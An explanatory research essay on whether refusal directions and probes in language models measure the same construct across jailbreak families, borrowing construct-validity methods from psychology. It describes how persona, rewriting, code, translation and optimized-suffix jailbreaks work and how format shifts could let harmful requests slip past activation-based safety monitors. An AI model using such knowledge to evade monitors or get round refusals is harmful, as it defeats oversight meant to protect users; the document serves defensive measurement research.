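# Does an internal refusal signal measure one construct across jailbreak families?

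## Refusal signals and jailbreak families

Companies train the language models behind chat assistants to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a crime or a weapon. A jailbreak is a way of presenting a forbidden request so that the model answers it anyway, and people have found many. To study what happens inside a model when it refuses or when a jailbreak succeeds, researchers take the numbers the model computes while processing a prompt and reduce them to a single number. They treat that number as a measure of how strongly the model tends to refuse. Any number used this way is a refusal signal.

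A good refusal signal is high for plainly worded harmful requests and low for plainly worded harmless ones. It is much less clear that the signal still measures the same thing when the request is part of a role-play, written as program code or in another language, or followed by a machine-generated string of characters.

### Activations, layers and positions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. These vectors pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96), and the vectors inside the network are called its activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes an update and adds it to the existing vector at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for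 Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel between layers, since each layer takes its input from it.

Reading an activation therefore requires choosing a layer and a token position. The position matters because the vector at a given token can carry information about earlier text but not later text. Most refusal signals are read at the end of the prompt, after the whole request. Chat templates add a few fixed tokens between the user's message and the answer. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for refusal at these post-instruction tokens. The tokens are the same for every prompt, so any difference between their activations must come from the text before them.

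### Directions and projections

Single entries of the vector mean little by themselves. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the residual stream, adjust the layers to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers look for directions instead, usually with the difference in means, which subtracts the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on a contrasting set.

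For example, suppose activations have two dimensions and average (5, 3) on harmful prompts and (1, 0) on harmless ones. The difference is (4, 3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.8, 0.6). To project an activation onto this direction, we multiply the matching entries and add the products. The harmful average projects to 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.8, and the harmless average to 0.8. A new prompt with the activation (3, 4) projects to 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.8, which is closer to the harmful average.

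But a prompt with the activation (6, 0) also scores 4.8. The two different activations get the same score because a projection discards everything at right angles to its direction. Equal scores therefore do not show that a model is in the same state. Some studies instead report the cosine, which divides the projection by the length of the activation. The two prompts then score 0.96 and 0.80, so the choice between two routine formulas can change how prompts rank.

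Studies also differ in how they compute a refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues averaged over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, computed a candidate vector for every layer and post-instruction position, and kept the one that worked best when they intervened with it. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) uses 256 prompts of each kind and fits a separate direction for each model, even among models that differ only in their pretraining run. One model's direction has to be rotated before it can be tried in another, so a projection of 4.8 can mean different things in different models.

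All these recipes contrast harmful prompts with harmless ones, but the result is called "refusal". Ordinary chat models refuse nearly all of the harmful prompts and answer nearly all of the harmless ones, so harmfulness and refusal can hardly be told apart in the fitting data. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their directions could represent "harm" or "danger", or something with no simple name.

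### Probes, sparse latents and interventions

Researchers can also get a number from activations by training a probe, a small and often linear classifier, to predict a label such as "malicious" while the language model stays frozen. A good probe shows that the activations contain enough information to recover the label, but not that the model uses this information. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, stresses this limitation.

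Difference in means and probes both start from labels that a researcher has chosen, while a sparse autoencoder is trained without labels. This separate network learns to approximate each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set, typically 16 to 128 times as many features as the activation has entries. Its training penalizes both reconstruction errors and having many features active at once. Each feature, or sparse latent, has its own direction and a strength on every input. If a latent is strong on the prompts that a model refuses, its strength can serve as a refusal signal, although someone still has to decide what the latent represents.

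To test whether a direction affects a model's output, researchers change the activations along it and observe the result. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs. In the example, adding (4, 3) to the harmless average (1, 0) gives the harmful average (5, 3). Ablation removes the component along the direction. For the activation (3, 4), it subtracts 4.8 × (0.8, 0.6) and leaves (−0.84, 1.12), whose projection is zero. Arditi and colleagues used these two operations to induce refusal of harmless requests and suppress refusal of harmful ones. The effect of steering also depends on the starting activation and on what later layers do with it, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes, so adding the same vector may have different effects on different prompts.

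### How attacks disguise a request

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic answer to a forbidden prompt P by submitting a modified prompt P′. The underlying request is the payload, and whatever the attacker puts around it or turns it into is the wrapper. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same idea as a transformation of the harmful prompt and adds a scoring rule. The judge compares the model's answer with the original request and is not given the disguised one. The attack success rate is the share of attacked requests that such a judge counts as harmfully answered.

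Wei and colleagues also allowed for a third outcome besides refusal and compliance, which they labelled "unclear". The model may not understand P′, or it may answer some other question. A scrambled prompt could therefore produce a low refusal signal because the model could not make out any request to refuse.

Wei and colleagues give two reasons why jailbreaks work. Under *competing objectives*, the prompt sets the model's safety training against its training to follow instructions and continue text plausibly. For example, an attacker can demand that the answer begin with an enthusiastic phrase, after which a refusal would be an odd continuation. When they replaced the phrase with a plain greeting, GPT-4 no longer gave the harmful answers. Under *mismatched generalization*, the model can handle a kind of input that its safety training never covered. The clearest example in 2023 was requests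 written in Base64, a scheme that encodes data as strings of letters and digits. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) still sorts attacks into these two categories.

More recent taxonomies are finer, but they disagree. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) distinguishes seven families by the mechanism through which a prompt gets past the safeguards. Xu and colleagues also identify seven types, but several of these depend on how the attacker produces the prompt, for instance by using the model's output probabilities or having a second language model write it. Their "strategy" class includes a well-known persona prompt, a persuasion attack and a code attack. This scheme suits a security survey but is not much help for studying activations, which depend on the text that reaches the model. The grouping below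 is therefore based on the text, with the nearest older categories listed alongside.

| Family | What happens to the payload | Nearest category in Giarrusso and colleagues | Failure mode in Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona and fiction | Stays readable, inside a role or story | Impersonation and fictional scenarios | Mostly competing objectives |
| Rewriting and persuasion | Gets new wording, or reasons for complying | Persuasion; semantic rewriting | Mismatched generalization for synonyms; persuasion fits less neatly |
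| Encoding and code | Becomes cipher text, program code or structured data | Encoding and obfuscation | Mismatched generalization |
| Translation | Moves to another, often less common language | Low-resource languages, as a separate case of encoding | Mismatched generalization |
| Optimized suffixes | Stays readable, followed by a string that a search procedure found | Automatic attacks, outside the seven families | No obvious fit |
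| Forced answer openings | Stays readable, with demands on how the answer starts | Goal-conflicting attacks | Competing objectives |

Some attacks fall outside this list. A multi-turn attack spreads the payload over several messages, so there may be no single prompt at which to read the signal. The newest classification schemes also include hybrid attacks. *JailBound* (2026), for example, has a category for hybrids whose parts each look harmless alone.

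Jailbreak attacks usually seem to combine techniques. Giarrusso and colleagues had 48 students attack a 7-billion-parameter Italian-English model and labelled the 1,364 resulting dialogues by technique. Most attacks received several labels. Researchers usually classify DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a widely copied prompt that casts the model as a character without rules, as a persona attack. But DAN also gives dense instructions and specifies how the answer must begin, so if it changes a refusal signal, the change may be due entirely to those features rather than the persona.

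### One payload, three wrappers

One mild payload from Wei and colleagues is the question of which tools one needs to cut down a stop sign. The model refuses when asked directly. Suppose an attacker wraps the question in three ways. In the persona version, a character who respects no laws explains the job. In the rewritten version, the user asks how road crews take down old signs. In the code version, the question is split across strings in an unfinished program for the model to complete. The model answers all three, and the refusal signal drops from 5.8 to about 2 each time on the toy scale above.

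The signal may measure refusal, as its name suggests. In that case, the model still represents the request as harmful, but the pressure to stay in character has weakened its inclination to refuse. Alternatively, the model may no longer represent the request as harmful. The signal would then fall because there is nothing left to refuse, or because the "refusal" direction was a harm direction from the start. A third possibility is that neither the representation of harm nor the inclination to refuse has changed. The fitting prompts were mostly short, direct questions and commands, so the fitted direction may have absorbed some of that style, and a block of code would then score differently whatever the request. The explanation may also differ among the three wrappers, in which case the signal has no single meaning across families.

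Fairly direct evidence shows that real attacks differ in this way. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the projections of successful jailbreak prompts onto a refusal direction at the post-instruction tokens and onto a harmfulness direction fitted at the last token of the user's message. In a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary harmful prompts were high on both and benign prompts were low on both. DAN prompts stayed high on harmfulness but fell on refusal. Prompts from PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, went negative on harmfulness while their refusal projection stayed active. CodeAttack, which recasts requests as code, lowered both projections to near the level of benign prompts. Qwen-2.5-7B showed similar patterns.

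Chua and colleagues summarize their findings as showing that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction, but under PAIR the model complied even though the refusal projection rose. Either the signal did not reflect the model's tendency to refuse these prompts, or something later overrode it. The lower harmfulness signal may also be accurate, since a rewrite can soften the request itself, as the question about road crews does.

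Style could also explain the code result. Ordinary benign prompts are a weak comparison here, and harmless requests in the same code format would be better. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) provides a similar control for fiction by placing a harmless goal, advice on protecting one's own work from piracy, in two different film scenarios, so that goal and framing can vary separately.

Work on probes shows how much style can matter. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell malicious from benign prompts and got accuracies above 98% on held-out prompts from the same datasets. They then replaced the harmful content of the malicious prompts with something innocent but kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. On one such set, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B correctly classified only 20.6% of the prompts as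 benign. When the researchers paraphrased the same harmless content, the figure rose to 96.0%. These probes were trained to detect harmfulness, so the result does not automatically apply to refusal directions, but it may, because refusal directions come from much the same datasets.

The simplest version of the style reading, that extra gibberish alone lowers the refusal signal, looks wrong for optimized suffixes. Arditi and colleagues found that an effective suffix lowered the signal to roughly the level of harmless prompts, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. The attention heads that contribute most to the signal, which are components that move information between token positions, also shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. This shift is equally consistent with the model registering less of the harm and with it being less inclined to refuse, and the analysis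 covers only one suffix on one small model.

### What depends on the answer

Signals of this kind are now used for safety monitoring as well as research. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how probes, first used for diagnosis, have become active safety monitors, partly because running them takes less compute than having another language model read the text. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) feeds the refusal-direction cosines from each layer into a jailbreak detector.

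A monitor can be useful without a settled interpretation of its signal. The detector in *Revisiting JBShield* looks for unusual patterns of cosines, which are useful whatever they mean. Interpretation becomes a problem with attacks that the developers did not test. An operator who sets an alarm threshold on plain requests assumes that a given score means the same thing in code or in Zulu. If the format alone lowers the score, harmful requests would get through with scores that look safe. Even for one kind of harm, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) lists transfer to other deployed systems as an open question.

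A claim that a jailbreak works by suppressing refusal assumes one of the three readings, and the right fix depends on which reading is correct. If the model recognizes the harm but complies anyway, developers should strengthen the link between recognition and refusal, as Chua and colleagues try to do with their fine-tuning method. If the model does not recognize the harm in a piece of code, it needs safety training that covers code. If only the style of the text changed the refusal signal, the measurement is at fault, and retraining the model because of that change would be a mistake.

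## Testing whether a direction measures one construct

Psychologists have long had the same problem with tests of intelligence and anxiety. Nobody can observe a person's true level of anxiety and compare it with a test score, so the evidence for the test has to be indirect. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explained how to assemble such evidence in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They call a postulated attribute of this kind a construct, and a test has construct validity to the extent that the evidence supports reading its scores as a measure of the construct. A model's inclination to refuse is also a construct. The model's answers are evidence about it, but a model might comply despite a fairly strong inclination to refuse, for example because the prompt dictated the opening words of the answer.

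Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test X whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. People can use X to predict sweating without interpreting the correlation, but anyone who claims that X measures proneness to anxiety has to rule out other explanations, such as academic ambition. Suppose X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of the students' tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. This pattern is consistent with anxiety but not with ambition. Cronbach and Meehl call the relations that a theory predicts for a construct its nomological network.

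The network for refusal is still sketchy, but parts of it are clear. A refusal signal should be higher before refusals than before compliant answers, and putting a request into a table should not change the signal unless it also changes how willing the model is to answer. In one of Cronbach and Meehl's examples, coaching raises pupils' test scores. If their schoolwork also improves, the test has some validity as a measure of intellectual functioning, but if only the scores rise, its validity is poor. Similarly, if a suffix lowers the refusal signal while the model goes on refusing, that is evidence that the signal is a poor measure of refusal.

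Cronbach and Meehl also treat validity as a matter of degree. They calculate that if a creativity test correlates 0.40 with knowledge of arithmetic, at least 16% of the test's variance (0.40 squared) is irrelevant to creativity. Similarly, if a refusal signal correlates 0.40 with prompt length, and length has nothing to do with refusal, at least 16% of the signal's variance is irrelevant to refusal.

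### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned this general advice into a procedure. They regard every test as a "trait-method unit", because a score depends on both the trait and the method of measuring it. In one data set from 1934, schoolchildren rated their classmates. Their ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated only 0.13 with courtesy on a word-association test. The ratings apparently reflected the children's general opinion of a classmate more than courtesy in particular.

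Nobody could have seen this from the courtesy ratings alone. Campbell and Fiske therefore recommend measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and tabulating all the correlations. They give four criteria for reading the table:

1. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate clearly above zero, and strongly enough to be interesting.
2. These same-trait correlations should exceed the correlations between different traits measured by different methods.
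3. They should also exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits should show the same pattern of correlations with one another whichever methods the tester uses.

The first criterion concerns convergent validity and the rest concern discriminant validity. Campbell and Fiske found that tests often failed the second criterion, even though it may look too obvious to state. Their classic example is a test of social intelligence with three kinds of subtest, which correlated between 0.23 and 0.31 with one another. The same subtests correlated between 0.29 and 0.40 with subtests of general mental alertness that used a different kind of task, so there was no sign that social intelligence was a separate trait.

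The methods being compared should be as independent as possible. Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on one continuum, where reliability is agreement between very similar ways of measuring a trait and validity is agreement between very different ways. Two refusal directions fitted on two random halves of the same prompts will probably agree, but that agreement would show only reliability.

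### Separating the two traits within a family

For refusal signals, the obvious traits are refusal and harm recognition, and the methods are the jailbreak families. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) has a similar scheme for evaluating model outputs, with direct, paraphrased and cross-lingual prompts as the methods. What counts as a trait or a method depends on the purpose of the study. Campbell and Fiske point out that a response habit one tester wants to exclude can be the trait another wants to measure. Someone studying how role-play affects models, for example, would treat the persona as the trait.

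To fill in the matrix, researchers need a refusal direction and a harmfulness direction from every family. The usual contrast between harmful and harmless prompts mixes the two, but a crossed design separates them. Within a single wrapper, the researchers sort prompts by payload and by what the model did:

| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful payload | Failed attack | Successful attack |
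| Harmless payload | Needless refusal | Ordinary answer |

Comparing failed attacks with successful ones isolates refusal, since the payload is harmful in both. Comparing successful attacks with harmless requests that the model answers isolates harm recognition, since the model answers in both. To isolate the effect of the wrapper, researchers compare the same payloads in two wrappers and keep only the payloads that the model refuses in both or answers in both.

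Suppose a signal averages 6 on failed attacks, 5 on successful attacks, 2 on needless refusals and 1 on ordinary answers. The usual contrast, failed attacks minus ordinary answers, gives a difference of 5. Refusal accounts for only 1 of those points and harmfulness for the other 4, so the contrast overstates how strongly the signal tracks refusal.

Filling the cells takes work because models rarely refuse harmless requests. Failed attacks may also carry more harmful payloads than successful ones, in which case comparing refused prompts with answered ones also measures severity. The best remedy is to find payloads that the model refuses in one version of a wrapper and answers in a slightly different version. Sampling several answers to the same prompt does not help, because the activations at the end of the prompt are identical whichever answer follows. The design also depends on correct refusal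 labels, which can be hard to get.

Encoded requests also complicate measuring harm recognition, because the model may not have decoded a request that the researcher knows is harmful. If it has not, the harmful and harmless prompts would produce nearly the same activations, and the fitted direction would mostly be noise.

### A worked matrix

With three families, the crossed design yields six directions. The next step is to score the same prompts with all six and correlate the scores. These prompts should not have been used in the fitting, and they should cover all four cells and all three wrappers. Campbell and Fiske warn that a sample with a restricted range distorts the correlations. For example, refusal and harm nearly coincide in ordinary plain requests, so even two well-separated directions would give similar scores on them.

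The invented matrix below meets the criteria. "R" marks a refusal direction and "H" marks a harmfulness direction. Same-trait correlations are in bold. The reliabilities, in parentheses, come from fitting each direction twice on separate prompts.

| | R persona | H persona | R code | H code | R translation | H translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R persona | (0.90) | | | | | |
| H persona | 0.45 | (0.92) | | | | |
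| R code | **0.70** | 0.33 | (0.85) | | | |
| H code | 0.35 | **0.72** | 0.50 | (0.88) | | |
| R translation | **0.75** | 0.37 | **0.68** | 0.34 | (0.90) | |
| H translation | 0.38 | **0.78** | 0.36 | **0.70** | 0.48 | (0.91) |

The same-trait correlations run from 0.68 to 0.78. Refusal and harm recognition correlate at most 0.50 within a family and at most 0.38 across families. Refusal directions from persona prompts and code prompts therefore rank the pool similarly, and their rankings differ more from those of the harmfulness directions. The two traits may still be related, since models may tend to refuse what they recognize as harmful.

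In the second matrix the reliabilities are the same, but the result is a clear failure:

| | R persona | H persona | R code | H code | R translation | H translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R persona | (0.90) | | | | | |
| H persona | 0.80 | (0.92) | | | | |
| R code | **0.30** | 0.31 | (0.85) | | | |
| H code | 0.28 | **0.32** | 0.82 | (0.88) | | |
| R translation | **0.35** | 0.34 | **0.25** | 0.27 | (0.90) | |
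| H translation | 0.33 | **0.36** | 0.26 | **0.28** | 0.78 | (0.91) |

The rest of the table rules out reading the bold values as weak convergence, even though a correlation of 0.25 would be clearly different from zero in a pool of several thousand prompts. The persona and code refusal directions correlate at 0.30, slightly less than the code refusal direction does with the persona *harmfulness* direction. Within the code family, refusal and harmfulness correlate at 0.82, close to the maximum of about 0.86 that their reliabilities of 0.85 and 0.88 allow (√(0.85 × 0.88)). The two code directions therefore measure almost the same thing, and it is specific to code.

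A matrix can also fail to distinguish refusal from harmfulness because all its correlations are high. If they were all around 0.85, the refusal directions would correlate strongly with each other, but just as strongly with the harmfulness directions. This is a real risk if researchers skip the crossed design and fit both directions on prompts where harm and refusal coincide.

Two traits are too few for the fourth criterion, because there is only one relation between them and so no pattern to compare. Campbell and Fiske suggest including traits that should be independent of each other. For prompts, the formality of the request would be a natural choice. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) update the criteria in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* by correcting the correlations for measurement error and testing the differences between them statistically.

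Campbell and Fiske list three possible explanations for a failure to converge: neither method measures the trait, only one does, or the trait is not a single thing. For example, the code direction might reflect how well the model has understood the program, or refusing a character's request and refusing a coding task might be different processes inside the model. For capability benchmarks, Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, recommends doubting the measure before the theory, because benchmark design is still immature. Doubting the measure first also seems sensible for directions, which take little compute to refit.

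Different ways of extracting a direction can serve as a second set of methods. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) computes one vector by difference in means and another by principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, from the same 50 pairs of prompts. Vectors that share all their prompts are not very independent, so agreement between them is closer to evidence of reliability than of validity. Agreement between a difference in means from persona prompts and a probe trained on code prompts would be much better evidence of validity.

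The correlation between two measures also depends on what it is computed across. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) used two text-analysis tools to score the same posts on several psychological traits. Within a post, the two tools' trait profiles correlated 0.71 on average, but across posts, the average correlation for any one trait was 0.06. The tools agreed about which traits tend to score high, but hardly at all about which posts score high on a given trait. The matrix for refusal signals needs correlations across prompts, to show whether the measures agree about which prompts score high.

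Researchers have already applied much of this logic to directions for other constructs. In *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) extracted vectors for six occupational roles, including two that are hard to tell apart, a corporate lawyer and a professor of corporate law. They built one version of each vector from questions inside the role's field and another from questions outside it. The two versions of a role's vector agreed better with each other than with the vectors for other roles, as the second criterion requires. The vectors were also very reliable, with split halves of the extractions agreeing at 0.99 or better. However, the researchers measured agreement by cosine, which can differ a great deal from correlation.

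### Correlation and cosine

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It is convenient because it requires no pool of prompts. But the matrix concerns scores, and how similarly two directions score a set of prompts depends on how the activations vary. If u and v are the directions and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together, the correlation between the two scores is

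u′Σv / √(u′Σu · v′Σv).

If two uncorrelated coordinates have variances 9 and 1, their covariance matrix is Σ = diag(9, 1). The directions u = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1) are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. But u′Σv = 9 − 1 = 8, while u′Σu and v′Σv both equal 9 + 1 = 10, so the scores along u and v have a correlation of 8/10 = 0.8. The correlation is high because both directions give the first coordinate the same weight, and that coordinate varies much more than the second.

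Two directions with a high cosine can also give uncorrelated scores. The directions (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. If the two coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances 1 and 100, the covariance of the scores is u′Σv = 100 − 100 = 0. The directions differ only in the second coordinate, which has nearly all the variance. Cosine and correlation agree for every pair of directions only if the activations vary equally in all directions.

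The coordinates of real activations do not seem to be on the same scale. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), a study of how models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, removed the five coordinates with the largest average magnitude before fitting and reading a refusal direction. This step would make little sense if all coordinates were on the same scale. Steering results also give a reason not to equate geometry with function. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering along geometrically distinct refusal directions has nearly identical effects on behaviour.

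In *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a fairly high cosine alongside poor transfer. They had language models move through a text maze in which an unavoidable wind carried the player to a reward or a punishment, and they fitted a direction that separated good from bad outcomes. They measured it by AUROC, the probability that a random good outcome scores above a random bad one, where 0.5 is chance. A direction fitted on outcomes reported as numbers kept at least 87% of its advantage over chance in every model when tested on outcomes reported in sentences.

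The researchers then varied whether the game announced the wind in advance. The model learned the same outcome afterwards either way, so a pure measure of good and bad outcomes should not have changed. But a direction fitted on announced winds kept only 24% to 55% of its advantage over chance on unannounced ones. In Qwen3-4B, its AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.58. Directions fitted separately on announced and unannounced episodes still had a cosine similarity of 0.75 at the layer tested.

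Not all of that drop shows a difference in meaning. Good and bad outcomes were easier to tell apart in announced episodes whichever set the direction came from, so the unannounced episodes may have contained less signal. A study of jailbreak families faces the same ambiguity when a persona direction does badly on code. The fair comparison is with a direction fitted on code, because if that one also does badly, the poor result is not specific to the persona direction.

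Σ describes a particular pool of prompts, so the correlation between the same two directions can change when the mixture of prompts changes. A reported correlation therefore means little without a description of the pool.

### Measurement invariance

Correlations and AUROC also cannot detect a wrapper that shifts every refusal score by the same amount. Suppose plain requests score between 5 and 7 if the model refuses and between 0 and 2 if it answers, so a threshold of 3.5 separates them perfectly. If a wrapper lowers every score by 4 without changing which requests the model refuses, the refused requests score between 1 and 3 and the answered ones between −4 and −2. The AUROC within the family is still 1, because every refused request still scores above every answered one. But all the scores are now below 3.5, so the old threshold marks every request as one that the model will answer. If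 the model refuses half of them, accuracy falls to 50%.

Psychologists call the missing property measurement invariance, which means that people with the same level of a trait get the same expected score whichever group they belong to. In a simple version, the score in each jailbreak family equals a + b × (inclination to refuse) + noise. Ranking within a family requires only that b is positive, but using one threshold for all families requires a and b to be the same in each. In the example, b stayed the same and a fell by 4. Adding a constant to one family's scores cannot change a correlation within that family, so a signal can have a high correlation there and still be useless to an operator with a single alarm threshold.

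A wrapper that makes the model less inclined to refuse should lower the score, so a lower score does not always mean that invariance has failed. Harmless payloads in the same wrapper help to separate the two cases, because the model had little inclination to refuse them even without the wrapper. If their scores also fall by 4, the wrapper probably shifts the measurement. If only the harmful payloads score lower, a real change in refusal or in harm recognition is more likely.

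Differences in average levels can also distort a matrix. *EviDial* (2026), a study of depression assessment, reports a matrix of nine symptoms by five assessment protocols. Correlations averaged 0.738 for the same symptom and 0.309 for different symptoms. Subtracting each participant's average lowered these to 0.620 and −0.069, so the positive correlation between different symptoms had come entirely from participants' overall levels. In a pool that mixes jailbreak families, a wrapper that lowers all six scores would likewise make the directions look more alike than they are. Researchers can check for this by subtracting each family's average and recomputing the matrix.

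*EviDial* also shows how hard it is to establish invariance. Its Chinese and English data gave quite different correlations, but they also came from different sources and used different instruments, so the paper makes no formal claim about invariance. Jailbreak datasets often have the same weakness, since a persona collection and a code collection may contain different requests. To compare families fairly, researchers have to put the same requests into every wrapper.

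### Differential prediction

A full matrix requires several directions, but *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a test for a single score. The researcher names the outcome the score should predict and a rival outcome it should not merely be predicting, then checks whether it predicts the intended outcome better. For a refusal signal, the intended outcome is the model's refusal, and the rival outcome is the harmfulness of the payload.

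The procedure first uses some of the prompts to convert the score into two probabilities, one that the model refuses and one that the payload is harmful. On the remaining prompts, it computes a loss for each prediction. The log loss, for example, is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. For each of these prompts, the procedure subtracts the refusal loss from the harmfulness loss, then tests whether the differences tend to be above zero. The null hypothesis is that the score predicts harmfulness at least as well as refusal. Rejecting it supports discriminant validity. Failing to reject it is inconclusive, because the sample may have been too small.

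The signal from the crossed design has averages of 6, 5, 2 and 1. If the four cells are equally large and every prompt scores exactly its cell's average, the signal separates harmful from harmless payloads with an AUROC of 1, and refused from answered prompts with an AUROC of 0.75. The comparison is useful because the 0.75 alone might suggest a decent refusal signal.

Coston's main example is a model that uses admission test scores and college grades to predict whether law students will get above-median grades in their first year. Its AUROC was 0.63 for first-year grades and 0.89 for whether the student was white, although race was not an input. It failed the test for race but passed for gender, which it predicted no better than chance.

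Coston presents the conversion into probabilities as a safeguard against differences in how common outcomes are, but it is only partial. In the law school data, 93% of the students were white. A score with no information about race would give everyone a 93% chance of being white, for an average log loss of about 0.25. An uninformative score for an evenly split outcome has a loss of 0.69, so race starts with a large advantage. The AUROC of 0.89 does not depend on this imbalance, so the original model clearly carries information about race. But Coston also tested a version trained to hide race, whose predictions correlated only 0.10 with race, less than with any of the measures of success. That version also failed, possibly because of the imbalance alone.

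This problem is easy to avoid with refusal signals. If all four cells of the crossed design are the same size, half of the prompts are harmful and half are refused, so both outcomes have the same baseline, 0.69. A study that repeats the test in every jailbreak family also has to correct for multiple tests, because otherwise one family may pass by chance.

### Whether methods made for people apply to models

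Some psychologists would object to borrowing these methods from their field. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, reviews studies that give language models questionnaires designed for people. Some models answer "agree" both when asked if they are extroverts and when asked if they are introverts. In one study of moral dilemmas, relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences. Lin argues that a scale validated on people does not stay valid when given to a model, and that the usual statistics do not automatically apply because a language model is neither a single participant nor a population of participants.

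These are good reasons not to give a model an anxiety inventory, but they are much weaker objections to the tests in this section, which don't give the model a human test. The units are prompts, each with its own activation and score, and the claim is that the score has the same relation to refusal in every family. Lin also holds that validity is a property of an interpretation of scores, and recommends designs that cross the content of a prompt with its presentation, as the crossed design does. The objection matters more when the units are whole models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) correlates the rankings of models on 56 benchmarks, and *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) correlates questionnaire scores across 25 models. These correlations describe differences between models and cannot show what a direction measures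 inside one of them.

A model may have no inclination to refuse, in which case a signal cannot measure one. This would make the measurement invalid under the account of validity that Freiesleben attributes to the psychologist Denny Borsboom, which requires a construct to exist and to cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben finds this too demanding for language models and prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account, which defines a construct by its relations to other things. On that view, "inclination to refuse" is a legitimate construct if the expected relations hold, and the tests above check whether they do.

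A direction's influence on behavior can differ from how well it measures a construct, so intervening on activations may not settle the causal question. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues found that their Llama role vectors passed the same checks as their Qwen vectors but hardly steered the model. Adding a role vector raised the share of answers fully in role by up to 22.8 percentage points on Qwen and by at most 7.0 on Llama. In the maze experiments by Li and colleagues, adding a natural-sized amount of the outcome direction changed 3.8% of Qwen3-4B's moves, while other directions of the same size changed at most 1%. But when they removed the direction, the difference between the model's moves after good and bad announcements stayed almost the same, at 0.303 compared with 0.313.

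Lin's warning about statistics does apply to jailbreaks. If 2,000 prompts are built from 100 payloads and 20 templates, they are not independent observations, and treating them as independent makes the uncertainty look far too small. Li and colleagues handled a similar problem by keeping all episodes from the same maze layout together when they split their data and estimated uncertainty. The equivalent for jailbreaks is to resample whole payloads and whole templates. Adding prompts also doesn't show whether a result holds for other models, so each model needs its own matrix.

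## The single refusal direction and what steering proves

Much of the research on refusal signals starts from a result by Arditi and colleagues. In each of 13 open chat models, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, they found a single direction that suppressed refusals when removed and induced them when added. The claim that a projection onto this direction measures a model's inclination to refuse needs separate evidence.

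### Choosing one direction

The harmful prompts came from published collections of requests that chat models should refuse, such as writing malware or a phishing scam. The harmless ones came from Alpaca, a general collection of tasks such as describing two benefits of going to college. Each combination of layer and post-instruction token gave one candidate vector, so Llama-3 8B, with 32 layers and 5 such tokens, had 160 candidates.

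To compare candidates, the researchers needed a quick way to score refusal. Chat models start most refusals with the same few words, so the researchers added up the probabilities of those opening tokens and converted the total, p, into log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). A score of zero means that a refusal and an answer are equally likely. The score is crude (for Llama-3 the only refusal token is "I"), but it doesn't require generating full answers.

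The researchers then tested each candidate on a separate set of prompts. Adding the vector had to push the average log-odds for harmless prompts above zero, and removing it had to leave the model's predictions on those prompts nearly unchanged. They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction may only block a word such as "I". From the remaining candidates, they chose the one whose removal most lowered the refusal score on harmful prompts.

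The chosen directions differ in where they come from in the network and in how strongly they induce refusal. The one for Llama-2 70B comes from about a quarter of the way through the network, and the one for Qwen 72B from more than three quarters of the way. The directions for Gemma 7B and Llama-3 70B met the same condition, but their effects on harmless prompts were very different. Adding the vector gave an average log-odds of 6.9 in Gemma 7B, equivalent to a refusal probability of about 99.9%, but only 0.13 in Llama-3 70B, equivalent to 53%.

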